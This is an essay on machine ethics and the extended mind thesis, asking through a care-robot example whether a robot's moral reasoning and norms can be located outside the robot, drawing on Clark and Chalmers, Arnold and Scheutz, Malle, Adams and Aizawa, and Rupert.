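# Can a robot's ethics extend beyond the robot? Moral reasoning spread across body, surroundings and other machines

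## What does it mean to locate a robot's ethics inside it or outside it?

Machine ethics studies how machines could make or follow ethical decisions, and whether they should. It lies between computer science and moral philosophy, and it covers only part of what people usually mean by the ethics of AI. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, separates AI systems as objects, tools that people make and use well or badly, from AI systems as subjects, whose own conduct needs ethical guidance. Machine ethics deals with AI systems as subjects, whereas privacy, bias and manipulation are questions about them as objects. In an early statement of the field's aims, *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) wanted machines to represent ethical principles explicitly. They described a machine that, within a narrow domain, derived a principle from examples of correct judgments and then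 used it to guide its own behaviour.

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. The term need not imply that anyone could blame the machine, and even a simple machine can qualify. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn begins with a robot vacuum cleaner that has a ladybird in its path. Ordinary models cannot take the insect into account, but Misselhorn reports that developers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that does.

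The usual way of sorting such machines comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes:

- *Ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. His robot example is the mechanical camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.
- *Implicit ethical agents*, whose design reflects ethical considerations, mostly about safety. An aircraft autopilot is the example that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) give in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines. The autopilot should get passengers to their destination safely, though its software contains no explicit ethics.
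- *Explicit ethical agents*, which identify and process ethical information and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. The vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds is a very modest case.
- *Full ethical agents*, which also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are Moor's model. A robot example would have to be imaginary, and not even Isaac Asimov's fictional robots qualify: Moor counts them as explicit agents, because they consult their three laws before acting.

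Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out that most existing robots belong to the first kind. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor's scheme never defines a moral agent, and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. Misselhorn similarly objects that implicit agents' moral qualities come entirely from their designers. In that sense, a machine's ethics can come from outside it. But the engineers are not part of the autopilot's ethical reasoning, because it does none. The dispute over where a robot's ethics is located is therefore mainly about explicit agents.

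In most designs for explicit agents, the robot perceives its surroundings, forms a plan, checks the plan against stored rules, and then acts, changes the plan or takes no action. An ethical governor, a software component that can block or alter a planned action, can do the checking. Newer designs keep this layout but change its components. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes adding an ethics module, controlled by a reasoning unit, to an agent that learns from rewards. Language models increasingly handle conversation, planning and task execution in social robots, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026). On the usual view, all of these components are part of the robot, so its ethics goes with it when it moves to another building.

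### A closed bathroom door

Eldercare shows why someone might want a different view. Misselhorn describes a care system that may have to decide whether to alert relatives or a medical service when a person has not moved for a while, and how long to wait first. Health, privacy, autonomy and the family's worries all matter, and they conflict.

Take a care robot in a residential home. A resident has gone into her bathroom and shut the door. She has been in there much longer than usual, and the robot must decide whether to enter uninvited because she may have fallen. If she has, every minute on the floor could make things worse. If she has not, a machine will have rolled in on her while she was washing. Several things could bear on the decision:

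- the robot's own microphone, which picked up a thud and then silence;
- a pressure sensor in the bathroom floor, which belongs to the building and registers a load spread over a wide area;
- a house rule on the home's server, which forbids entering a closed bathroom uninvited unless there is good reason to fear an injury;
- a nurse two corridors away, who knows that this resident takes out her hearing aid to wash and would not hear a knock;
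- a second robot, which passed the resident an hour ago and recorded that she was unsteady on her feet.

Only the microphone is part of the robot. A designer could still keep the usual view, that the robot makes the decision, by copying the house rule into its memory and treating the floor sensor, the nurse and the second robot as sources of input. On a rival view, the whole arrangement makes the decision and the robot is one part of it. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, move toward the rival view when they propose that norms should extend across the joint activity of people and machines. Anderson, Ishiguro and Fukushi (2010), in *Involving Interface*, had already applied the same body of philosophy, which began with a claim about people, to robots and moral accountability.

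### Otto's notebook

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the skull and skin can be literal parts of a thinking process. Its standard source is *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), whose best-known argument compares two museum visitors. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too.

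Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had his belief before he opened his notebook, since the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her. They then imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks there. If the two men have different beliefs but are identical inside, then their beliefs are not wholly inside them.

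The example rests on a general test, now known as the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of our thinking if it does a job for us while we work on a task, and we would readily call the same job part of our thinking if it went on in the head. The computer game Tetris illustrates this. Players must fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can turn a shape on the screen with a button or turn it in their imagination. Turning it with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, and imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so the turning on the screen replaces a step they would otherwise have taken in their heads.

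Under this principle, Otto's notebook is a strong candidate for being part of his mind because he rarely acts without it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them automatically. A guidebook that he opened once would not qualify. Otto also consciously accepted each entry in the notebook at some time in the past, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this. They see no reason in principle why another person could not play the notebook's role, as one partner in a very interdependent couple might for the other.

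We can apply the test to the care robot by imagining that the house rule is stored in the robot's own memory and used in exactly the same way. On the usual view, the rule would then clearly be part of the robot's ethical decision-making, because the robot checks its plans against its stored rules. By parity, the rule's being on a server down the hall is not in itself a reason to exclude it.

Otto, though, has a mind before he picks up the notebook, and the argument is about how far that mind extends. A care robot may have no mind to extend. The argument applies to a robot only if its "moral reasoning" means only the processing that turns information about a situation into a decision that takes moral considerations into account. That is a reasonable way to talk about machines, and it leaves open whether the processing involves any understanding. Philosophers have serious objections to the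 thesis even for Otto, and some of them apply more strongly to a robot.

### Embedded, extended, distributed

Much of the disagreement is about whether a process merely depends on outside things, which makes it *embedded*, or has them as parts, which makes it *extended*. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, illustrates the difference with two ways of getting around a strange city. Traffic signs help a driver, but they are there for everyone and the driver only reads them. A personalised phone map that tracks its user's position is a better candidate for being part of the navigation process, because the person and the device are more closely integrated.

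Heersmink draws the same distinction in moral thinking. An engineer with a dilemma may consult a professional code of conduct. Somebody else wrote the code, and information flows only from it to the engineer, so it supports the reasoning from outside. A person facing a hard choice may instead write out the pros and cons, compare them, and revise the list in light of the comparison. The list can then become part of the reasoning. Heersmink sees a spectrum between these clear cases, with no sharp point at which an outside aid becomes part of the reasoning.

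*Distributed cognition* is information processing carried out by people and artefacts together, with no need for a central thinker. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the idea by studying how a navy crew uses charts and instruments to bring a ship into harbour. Otto's notebook serves one man's purposes, whereas a navigation team or a scientific laboratory may work without any single person whose intentions the whole system carries out.

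The care home could fit any of these descriptions, depending on how its builders set up the system. The robot's reasoning is embedded in the building if the floor sensor sends an alarm and the robot does everything else. Its reasoning is arguably extended if it queries the sensor repeatedly, updates its estimate of how likely a fall is after each reading, and relies on the server to weigh privacy against injury. The decision is distributed if the second robot supplies a warning, the server rules out some options, the nurse settles a doubtful point and the first robot opens the door, with none of them handling the whole problem.

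### Three claims that people run together

"The robot's ethics extends beyond the robot" can mean at least three things:

(a) The robot's ethical behaviour depends on things outside it.

(b) Those things are parts of its moral reasoning.

(c) Moral evaluation, or responsibility, belongs to the larger system.

Claim (a) is almost undeniable. If the floor sensor is disconnected, the robot may wait outside while the resident lies on the tiles. But the robot's conduct can also depend on things that play no part in how it decides. It needs electricity and a doorway wide enough to let it through, and no one thinks that the doorway takes part in moral reasoning.

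The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make this point against the extended mind thesis in general. The nerves that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that something is part of the thinking because it is coupled to a thinker.

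The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that ultrasound scanning shares in moral agency, because it shows parents possible conditions in the foetus and so confronts them with a decision about the pregnancy that they might otherwise never have faced. Heersmink agrees that the technology deeply influences the decision, but he denies that the scanner has any moral agency. He thinks the case is better described as embedded, because the parents do the reasoning, using information from the scan. If he is right, (a) is true of the scanner and (b) is false.

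These points leave (b) open, but they show that it needs its own argument. Clark and Chalmers offer one in Otto's case, based on the role his notebook plays and on how constantly and readily he uses it. Anyone who counts the floor sensor as part of the care robot's moral reasoning needs a comparable argument about the sensor.

The step from (b) to (c) fails for a different reason. Heersmink grants that a person and a closely integrated tool can form a single extended agent, but he holds only the human responsible, arguing that a tool has no intentions and does not suffer when punished. He applies the same reasoning to the ship. If a sailor forgets to calibrate a sighting instrument and the ship hits a rock, the sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility, depending on navy policy, but the instrument bears none, even though it took part in the navigation.

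Otto's case can make (c) look more automatic than it is. Clark and Chalmers suggest that Otto himself is the extended system, body and notebook together. If he sends a friend to the wrong street because of a careless entry, we can blame the extended system simply by blaming Otto, whom we could already blame. A care robot has no such person at its centre. We can't sensibly blame the robot alone, and connecting it to a floor sensor and a server does not, on the face of it, produce something we can blame.

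Claim (c) also contains two separable ideas. One can judge that the arrangement in the care home decided badly, because it left an injured woman on the floor for an hour, without holding the arrangement responsible. The first judgment concerns how well the arrangement worked, measured against what the resident was owed. Responsibility requires someone or something that can answer for the failure.

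(c) also doesn't require (b). Suppose every step of the robot's reasoning ran on a chip inside its casing, without help from a floor sensor, server, nurse or second robot. The home that bought it, set it to work and left it alone with the residents might still have to answer for what happened in the bathroom.

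## Why do some researchers say a robot's norms should extend beyond the robot?

Most designers would either store the care home's rule about closed bathrooms inside the robot or train the robot until it behaved as if it had such a rule. Arnold and Scheutz, who study human–robot interaction at Tufts University, doubt that either method is enough for a machine that works among people. The bathroom rule is an example of a *norm*, a rule or shared expectation about what anyone may, must or must not do in a given setting. Their argument for extended norms goes roughly like this:

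1. A robot that learns people's preferences statistically, from observations and attempted actions, gets too little explicit guidance about what it ought to do.
2. Explicit norms stored in the robot give it more guidance, but they leave a good deal unspecified.
3. People and machines may have to work out together which norm applies, and what counts as a setting for it, while they share information, trust one another and revise their plans.
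4. Explicit guidance must therefore extend across the joint activity of people and machines, and cannot sit solely in representations inside the robot.

Arnold and Scheutz's conclusion is stronger than their premises. They say that the reasoning "may need to be distributed", but they conclude that guidance "must be extended". Some situations require no negotiation. If the bathroom door is open and the resident is brushing her teeth, the robot can go on its way. The premises support the weaker conclusion that a robot must be able to share the work of interpreting a norm when the situation calls for it. That requirement would still rule out many designs.

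### What a robot can't learn by watching

Arnold and Scheutz defend the first two premises at more length in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023). They mainly criticize inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people, infers what rewards would explain their behaviour, and learns to earn those rewards.

If the care robot watches the staff for a year and never sees anyone open a closed bathroom door, it can't tell whether the home forbids this or the staff never had a reason to do it. If it does see a nurse walk in, it can't conclude that the home allows this, because the nurse may have broken a rule without anyone noticing. And a nurse who always knocks may be obeying a rule, or may just have found that knocking gets a better reception. Arnold and Scheutz think these differences matter because a machine that misses the best action only loses some reward, whereas one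 that fails in an obligation might break the law. The differences also matter in new situations. If a truck is about to hit a distracted pedestrian, someone nearby should push the pedestrian clear, but a machine that has never seen anyone push in that setting has no incentive to do it.

This argument is strong against a machine that only watches, but weaker against a language model, which learns from text in which people state rules, complain about breaches and make excuses. Arnold and Scheutz also consider training such models on human feedback, and they ask whether 100 examples, or 1,000, or more would capture a request like "wait for your turn". Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and such improvement can remove doubts about the number of examples. They also raise an objection that applies however many examples there are. When norms conflict, they say, the answer often depends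 on how people interpret the circumstances and which principles they use to justify a choice, so the people rating the examples may disagree too much for the model to learn a clear preference.

In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz also says that "norm alignment" would be a better name for what roboticists call "value alignment", the problem of making a machine's behaviour consistent with human values. One reason, already given in the 2023 essay, is that a "value" in reinforcement learning is a number, such as the reward a machine can expect, and may have little to do with the values people appeal to in moral reasoning.

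Stored rules have a different weakness. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot paused in a curb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross the street. The robot was right to follow the rule of waiting for the light, but that rule has an unstated limit, which is that you don't wait in the only place where someone else can get through. Arnold and Scheutz call such unstated purposes and limits the *spirit* of a norm, and they doubt that adding more qualifications to the rule would capture it.

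### A child in a bar

The third premise, about settings, is meant to show that the norms extend beyond the robot. The best example in the 2023 essay is a rowdy bar where a bartender has had to bring in their child for a short time. Customers who would normally swear freely should now watch their language. A robot that classified the room as a bar would still be correct, but the norm about how to talk around children now applies there, which it usually doesn't. A norm can also stop applying in a place where it usually does. Two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into an elementary school, but perhaps not if it is summer and they are there to do maintenance.

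Arnold and Scheutz argue that norms help to determine what the context is, so a robot needs to do more than recognise its context and then look up the norms for it. Suppose paramedics enter a library to help someone who has collapsed, then carry the patient out through an office and a bookshop. The emergency suspends the library's rule of silence and joins three places that normally have different rules into one area where everybody makes way. But an electrician in a utility room can carry on making a critical repair to the building's circuits, because that work is also urgent for safety. The boundaries of this area depend on what the norm is for, so they can't be read from a floor plan.

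The bar example does not obviously require the robot to negotiate with people. A regular customer who walks in and sees the child will quieten down without consulting anyone, and a robot that could see the child and knew the purpose of the norm could do the same. The example shows that a robot needs to store the reasons behind its norms.

The premise is more convincing when someone's words change what is permitted. If the resident calls "come in", her call makes it acceptable for the robot to enter. The robot could not have reasoned its way to her permission beforehand, because she hadn't yet given it. A manager's instructions can work similarly. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a shop where an unprecedented spill has made one aisle dangerous and the manager tells the cleaning robot to clean a different one. The robot's training may contain nothing like this spill, and it has no time to experiment,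 so it needs a reason from outside that it can act on at once.

### Other arguments for looking beyond the robot

Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who came up with the example of Otto's notebook, argues in *Reasons, robots and the extended mind* (2001) that our capacity for advanced reasoning depends heavily on close partnerships between brains and "knowledge-rich artifacts and technologies". Despite its title, the paper is mainly about human reason. Anderson and colleagues apply a similar idea to ethics. They start from the premise that social, technological and physical factors together enable and constrain our notions of morality.

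This matters to robot designers because a human adult is the usual model of a full ethical agent. If Clark is right, a nurse who decides well about a resident does so with the help of care plans, handover notes and colleagues. A designer who tries to fit all of a robot's moral reasoning inside the robot would then be copying a kind of human reasoner that never existed. But the argument is about how human brains came to reason as they do, so it makes extended norms for robots more plausible without showing that a robot needs them.

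Ienca (2017), in *Cognitive Technology and Human-Machine Interaction*, offers a theoretical reason that applies to both machine ethics and cyborg ethics, which deals with human-machine hybrids. Ienca says machine ethicists have long argued over whether AI systems have the cognitive capacities that moral status requires, but nobody has explored which theory of cognition best explains those capacities. He suggests that both fields could share a theory based on the extended mind. If a nurse's earpiece and a care robot were connected to the same bathroom floor sensor, it would be odd to use one account of where thinking stops for the nurse and another for the robot. That is a reason to treat the two cases alike, but one could also do so by holding that all thinking happens inside the nurse's head and the robot's casing.

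The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the extended mind. In *A human-centered approach to AI ethics* (2020), he argues that robots have cognitive states but have no welfare and are not responsible for anything, and he encourages people to stop designing them as if they were human ethical deliberators. In his summary of a talk, published in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley* (2020), he says that ethics requires a system whose behaviour would differ in the right ways if circumstances were different, not one that merely turns an input signal into an output signal. He thinks part of the system's processing must therefore have the structure of deliberation. But in his view the robot should not deliberate about its own obligations, because it can't have any for the foreseeable future.

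At the bathroom door, a robot of this kind might compare the results of waiting two more minutes with those of going in, and might consider what the home owes the resident, but it would not consider any duty of its own. In Chrisley's account, then, the robot has no obligations but still deliberates, so a designer could accept his whole case and still build a robot that does all its reasoning on board.

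Some computer scientists start from *sociotechnical systems*, which are people, organisations, rules and machines considered as one working arrangement. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* treats ethics as how such a system governs itself, considering the values of the people affected, the norms that constrain each agent, and the outcomes. The system's norms then give each agent a basis for its decisions. Here too, a robot could carry its own copy of the norms and consult nobody.

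### Something in the mind

The most direct opposition to extended norms comes from a paper Scheutz himself co-wrote. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) note that sociologists and economists often treat norms as an external force on behaviour, but object that this doesn't explain how the force works on anyone. They say a person who complies with a norm "must have something in their mind" that lets the action conform to it, which they call a norm representation.

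Their definitions are exact enough to test. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of one another. An agent *represents* a norm if it knows that both conditions hold, and it *complies* with the norm if it also tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A robot that stays out of a bathroom only because the door is locked is not complying with a norm.

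Malle and colleagues also sketch a representation that could relate an action to a context, written D(A, C), and give the pair a number from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). Entering a bathroom uninvited might get 0.1 when the resident has just shut the door and 0.9 after a thud and a long silence. If every available action would break some norm, the robot chooses the one whose violations are least serious in total, with violations of stronger norms counting as more serious.

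The paper gives context as much weight as supporters of extended norms do. When people were asked what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. The paper describes two ways a robot could handle this. It could collect enough clues to decide which context it is in, then activate the norms for that context. Or it could skip that decision and let each feature activate its own norm, so that a closed door activates one and the sound of a fall activates another. The second method relies on related features occurring together in the world. The surroundings then help determine which norms are activated together, although the norms are still in the robot.

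This design also includes interaction with people. The robot's builders give it a starting estimate of how widely people follow each norm, and it improves the estimate by watching and questioning people. If someone gives it a goal that doesn't match its duties, it can ask for clarification. People are a source of information about norms, and the robot stores what it learns from them.

The reply shows that a robot which complies with a norm needs some representation of it, but not that the representation must be inside the robot. Read strictly, the definition of compliance may also be too demanding for any current robot, because it requires the robot to know what a community demands and act for that reason. Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, saw no evidence that robots are social agents in a sense that requires such understanding. An internalist can relax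 the definition and count any stored entry as a representation if it guides behaviour in the right way. But then, by the parity principle, the house rule on the server can count too.

Norms may also start outside the robot and move in. *Mindshaping and AI* (Dorsch, 2025) explores how a social robot might learn to represent psychological states, keep its behaviour in line with changing norms and eventually regulate itself by them. A robot brought up this way, through interaction with people, would need the nurse's guidance less and less, whereas we would expect that need to continue if the guidance were permanently spread between them.

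### What it means to ask where a norm is

Philosophers of social institutions have a similar dispute about people. Petracca and Gallagher, in *Norms are relational* (2025), take up what they call the "where" question: where are norms located? They are writing about economic institutions, and their starting point is the economist Douglass North, who described institutions as the rules of the game in a society and traced them to "shared mental models", the similar pictures of the world that people carry in their heads. In the care home, the possible answers would look something like this:

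- *In minds.* The norm is the shared belief of staff and residents that one doesn't walk in on people in the bathroom.
- *In rules.* The norm is the house rule, whether or not anybody remembers it.
- *In both.* The belief and the rule each carry part of the norm.
- *In the relation between people and the institution.* The norm is in the practice of knocking, waiting, calling out and letting someone in.

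Petracca and Gallagher defend the last answer. As enactivists, they understand thinking as something people do by actively engaging with their surroundings, and they want to explain norms without mental models. On their view, the bathroom norm would still exist if someone deleted the file from the server but everyone kept knocking. A new rule uploaded to the server would not become a norm if everyone ignored it.

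Malle and colleagues could agree with much of that. By their definition, a norm exists only if enough people follow it and demand it of one another, so the norm itself is already in the community. They place only its *representation* inside the agent. Both sides can therefore accept that norms are located outside the robot, and we learn very little from that about how the robot reasons. The two sides disagree about whether someone who takes part in the practice also needs an inner representation of it.

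Robots make this disagreement more pressing, because a new robot hasn't grown up in any practice. An engineer has to put something into it before its first day at the home. Arnold and Scheutz are clear in the 2023 essay that this should include explicit norms. They divide the robot's learning into four tasks:

1. Learn which surroundings count as which norm context.
2. Learn an explicit representation of the norms for that context.
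3. Learn which consistent set of those norms to follow.
4. Learn which actions, within those limits, best achieve its goals.

They consider only the fourth task solved. Their worked example is a request for directions, which can happen in a hotel lobby, on a pavement or over the phone, so the robot can't recognise the context by its physical features. The norm is roughly that someone who knows the way to a place should tell a person who wants to know it. A clause limits this to normal cases, which allows for exceptions such as a fleeing robber who wants to know the way out of a shopping centre. People can question and correct the representation in conversation, but it is part of the robot's own architecture.

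Accountability is a large part of the reason. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scheutz's laboratory, says that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when those norms conflict, whereas an agent that has only learned which actions to choose can't represent the conflict. Explicit norms can still be bad, and Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, question the whole aim of building robots to comply with norms.

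### Insufficient, or outside?

All three premises could be true even if the robot reasoned alone. Suppose it calls the nurse, who tells it about the resident's hearing aid. The robot adds to its stored norm that silence from someone who can't hear a knock is not a refusal, then applies the revised norm and opens the door. The robot had learned too little from observation, its stored norm was incomplete, and a conversation settled how the norm applied, but the robot still took every step from the revised norm to the action by itself.

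Researchers are working on robots and software agents of roughly this sort. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus present a way for an AI system to plan with norms that change while it works with people. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) start from the fact that an agent must respect norms but also depart from them when blind obedience would make things worse. They propose guidelines for reasoning about when a departure is justified, based on Jürgen Habermas's theory of how people make and assess claims in conversation. An incomplete norm can therefore be a reason to give the robot better ways to revise it.

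As it stands, the argument for extended norms shows that a fixed stock of stored norms is insufficient, but not that the rest of the guidance is located outside the robot. Arnold and Scheutz's wording partly fits this weaker reading. They object to locating norms "solely" inside the AI system and describe extended norms as "supported by external cues", a phrase that could also describe an engineer who consults a professional code.

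They go further, suggesting that some principles are not self-contained and become accessible only through what the agent does and how others respond. Suppose the care robot opens the bathroom door a few centimetres and announces itself. The resident shouts "Not you!" and the robot stops. The nurse hears this over the robot's microphone and says she will be there in a minute, and the robot stays at the gap and listens until she arrives. Nobody began with the rule that a nurse may enter but a robot may not. It emerged from the robot's half-finished action and the resident's answer, and the nurse was needed to act on it.

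An internalist can still say that at each moment the robot acted on some state inside it. But so does a person doing long multiplication on paper, who holds only a digit or two in mind at a time. Petracca and Gallagher recall that Clark used this example to explain institutions, which he thinks can take over work from the mind as pen and paper do. Anyone who accepts that the written digits are part of the multiplication can't exclude the resident and the nurse from the robot's moral reasoning merely because the robot always had an inner state. Someone who thinks the digits only help with the multiplication will also think the resident's shout only helped the robot.

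## When is something outside a robot part of its moral reasoning, and when does it only help?

To decide whether the resident's shout was part of the robot's reasoning, we need a test for when something outside the robot counts as part of it. Clark and Chalmers draw four conditions from the way Otto uses his notebook: *constancy* (he rarely acts without it), easy *access*, automatic *trust* and *past acceptance* of each entry. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark uses only the first three. He concludes that a book in his home library is not part of his mind, and neither is Google on a phone, because people don't (or shouldn't) believe whatever it returns. Other people usually fail the test too, because we tend to scrutinise their opinions.

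The four conditions suit the care home's house rule better than its floor sensor. Gertler notes that the original argument has two parts, one about processing outside the brain and one about beliefs stored outside it. The conditions are about stored beliefs. The house rule is stored information, but the floor sensor mostly produces new information.

| | Constancy | Access | Trust | Past acceptance |
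|---|---|---|---|---|
| House rule on the server | Yes, if the robot checks it before every entry | Yes, while the network works | Yes | By the manager, never by the robot |
| Floor sensor | Only in rooms that have one | Yes | Only if the robot doesn't check it against its microphone | No, each reading is new |
| Nurse | No, she goes off shift | Sometimes | Depends on the subject | No |

The *house rule* is the best candidate. A brief network failure doesn't disqualify it, because Otto showers without his notebook and Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, adds that for online resources the information itself must be available, not just a working device. A robot with a perfect radio link to a server that is down has no rule to consult. The rule doesn't meet the fourth condition, since the robot never consciously accepted it, but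 the same is true of everything in the robot's own memory. That condition therefore doesn't distinguish the server from the robot, and the rule on the server counts if a copy on board would.

The *floor sensor* has a weaker claim to being part of the robot's moral reasoning. If its pressure pad were in the robot's wheels, we would call what it did sensing and say that the reasoning began when the robot used the reading. So the sensor only helps, unless its own electronics do some of the reasoning, such as estimating how likely a fall is.

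The *nurse* is not part of the robot's moral reasoning in general, but she might be on a narrow subject. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter could hold a regular diner's beliefs about which meals the diner likes. If the robot always asks this nurse about the resident's washing habits and always accepts her answer, she could similarly hold the robot's beliefs about those habits.

The trust condition is awkward for designers. We would want a care robot to check the sensor against its microphone, and to query an instruction that seemed likely to hurt someone. But each check makes the outside thing a weaker candidate for being part of the robot's reasoning, so by this test a robot's ethics would extend furthest if it trusted outside things without checking them.

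### Why didn't the pencil think?

Adams and Aizawa believe no list of this kind can work. Their opening joke is that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Someone might also keep a rock always to hand, use it a lot and trust it implicitly, and it still wouldn't be part of their memory. The rock isn't a great example, because it holds no information to retrieve. They say that whether something is part of thinking depends on the kind of process going on in the thing itself, so we need a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes thinking from everything else.

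Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, thinks much of this dispute comes from a misunderstanding. He claims that the right kind of coupling makes the pencil a working part of a system that thinks, not that the pencil itself thinks. A part need not have every property of the whole. For example, a single brain cell doesn't know any arithmetic. This answers the joke, but we still need to know which kinds of coupling are the right kind.

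Adams and Aizawa's own mark has two components. The first is *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Your thought of a tree has it, but a white flag and the entries in Otto's notebook don't, because they mean what they do only by agreement. Clark objects that someone solving a problem in set theory can picture two overlapping circles, and that this is surely thinking even though the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention fixes what circles on paper mean, and the mental image may get its meaning in some other way. They also require only that thinking involve some non-derived content, without saying how much. Clark thinks this concession removes their objection to counting the notebook as part of Otto's thinking, because the notebook is connected to a brain that has plenty of non-derived content.

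The words of the house rule get their meaning from people, whether they are stored on the server or in the robot. If the requirement therefore disqualifies the server, it also disqualifies the robot's memory, and the robot may have no moral reasoning to extend. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks that the robot's ethics is inside the robot. The nurse is the only candidate in our table who clearly has thoughts of the required sort. Smart similarly observes in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* that a machine system that includes people might meet Adams and Aizawa's requirement even if the machine alone did not. He adds that some machines, especially those organised like neural networks, might have non-derived content of their own.

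The second component is *causal*. Human memory shows regular patterns that a notebook doesn't, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any one science could cover brains and such a variety of tools. Clark replies that geochemistry combines two sciences with different methods, and that the processes inside the brain may turn out to be just as mixed.

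This objection is much weaker against the care robot. Its on-board memory and the server down the hall could use the same model of disk and run the same software, so nothing here corresponds to the difference between brain tissue and paper. Adams and Aizawa also argued that DVD players, phones and personal computers process information but can't handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive cars. Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, point out that AI systems now perform such tasks.

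### Rupert's more cautious explanation

The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a different objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He grants that extended thinking is possible, and that thinking may depend on surroundings in ways nobody expected. Suppose you are in a room with one friend and want to speak to her. You could search a detailed mental picture of the room for something that matches her face, but it is easier to turn toward the only living thing there. Using the room this way saves your brain some work, and an embedded account can explain this while keeping the thinking in your head. If the extended account explains nothing further, Rupert says, we should prefer the embedded one because it changes less of what we already accept.

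He also rejects the idea that someone's surroundings must be part of their thinking just because we can't understand the thinking without them. To fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland, we need to know something about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Clark and Chalmers think simplicity favours their side. Nobody says that Inga believed the address was in her memory, consulted it, and then formed a belief about 53rd Street. The extra step is pointless for her, so they think it is also pointless to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, looked, and then formed the belief. Rupert disagrees, and presents a "conservatism-or-simplicity" argument against extension in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012).

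We doubt that either side can win this argument over the robot. An engineer would say that the planning software requested the rule and the database returned it, and the log would record both events. So the extra step isn't pointless, and the extended account loses the advantage it had with Otto. But the engineer would describe a database inside the casing the same way, so the embedded account has no obvious reason to draw its boundary at the casing rather than around the planning software alone.

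In *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition*, Wheeler considers whether experiments with robots could settle the matter, and discusses some promising cases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended robots that keep checking the world instead of maintaining a detailed internal model of it. Froese and colleagues simulated a very simple artificial nervous system that began to oscillate and behave chaotically once they connected it to a body and an environment. They concluded that one could explain its behaviour only by treating all three as a single system.

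Wheeler is not convinced, because a robot and its surroundings may form one system of which only a part does the thinking. Similarly, a steam engine and its governor constantly change each other's behaviour, but we can still tell the engine's speed from the angle of the governor's arm. He puts the burden of proof on the extended view because the embedded view is less controversial, and concludes that robotics can't directly show the extended view to be true.

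Wheeler does think AI could help indirectly. If we derive the mark of the cognitive from human psychology, we may mistake accidents of the human brain for requirements. AI, understood as the study of all possible minds, could supply a mark that doesn't mention location, which we could then use to find where thinking occurs. Wheeler's candidate is a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols, some of which could be outside the body. By that standard, the robot and the server together might qualify. If no such argument for extended cognition succeeds, he says, AI researchers can treat the idea as just a source of inspiration.

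### Where would the robot's mind stop?

Critics also worry that an extended mind would grow without limit. Smart quotes Clark's admission that it would be silly to credit him with knowing everything in an encyclopaedia because he had paid the instalments and stored it in his garage. The constancy and trust conditions are supposed to rule out such cases. Clark and Chalmers think the Internet would probably fail these conditions too, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

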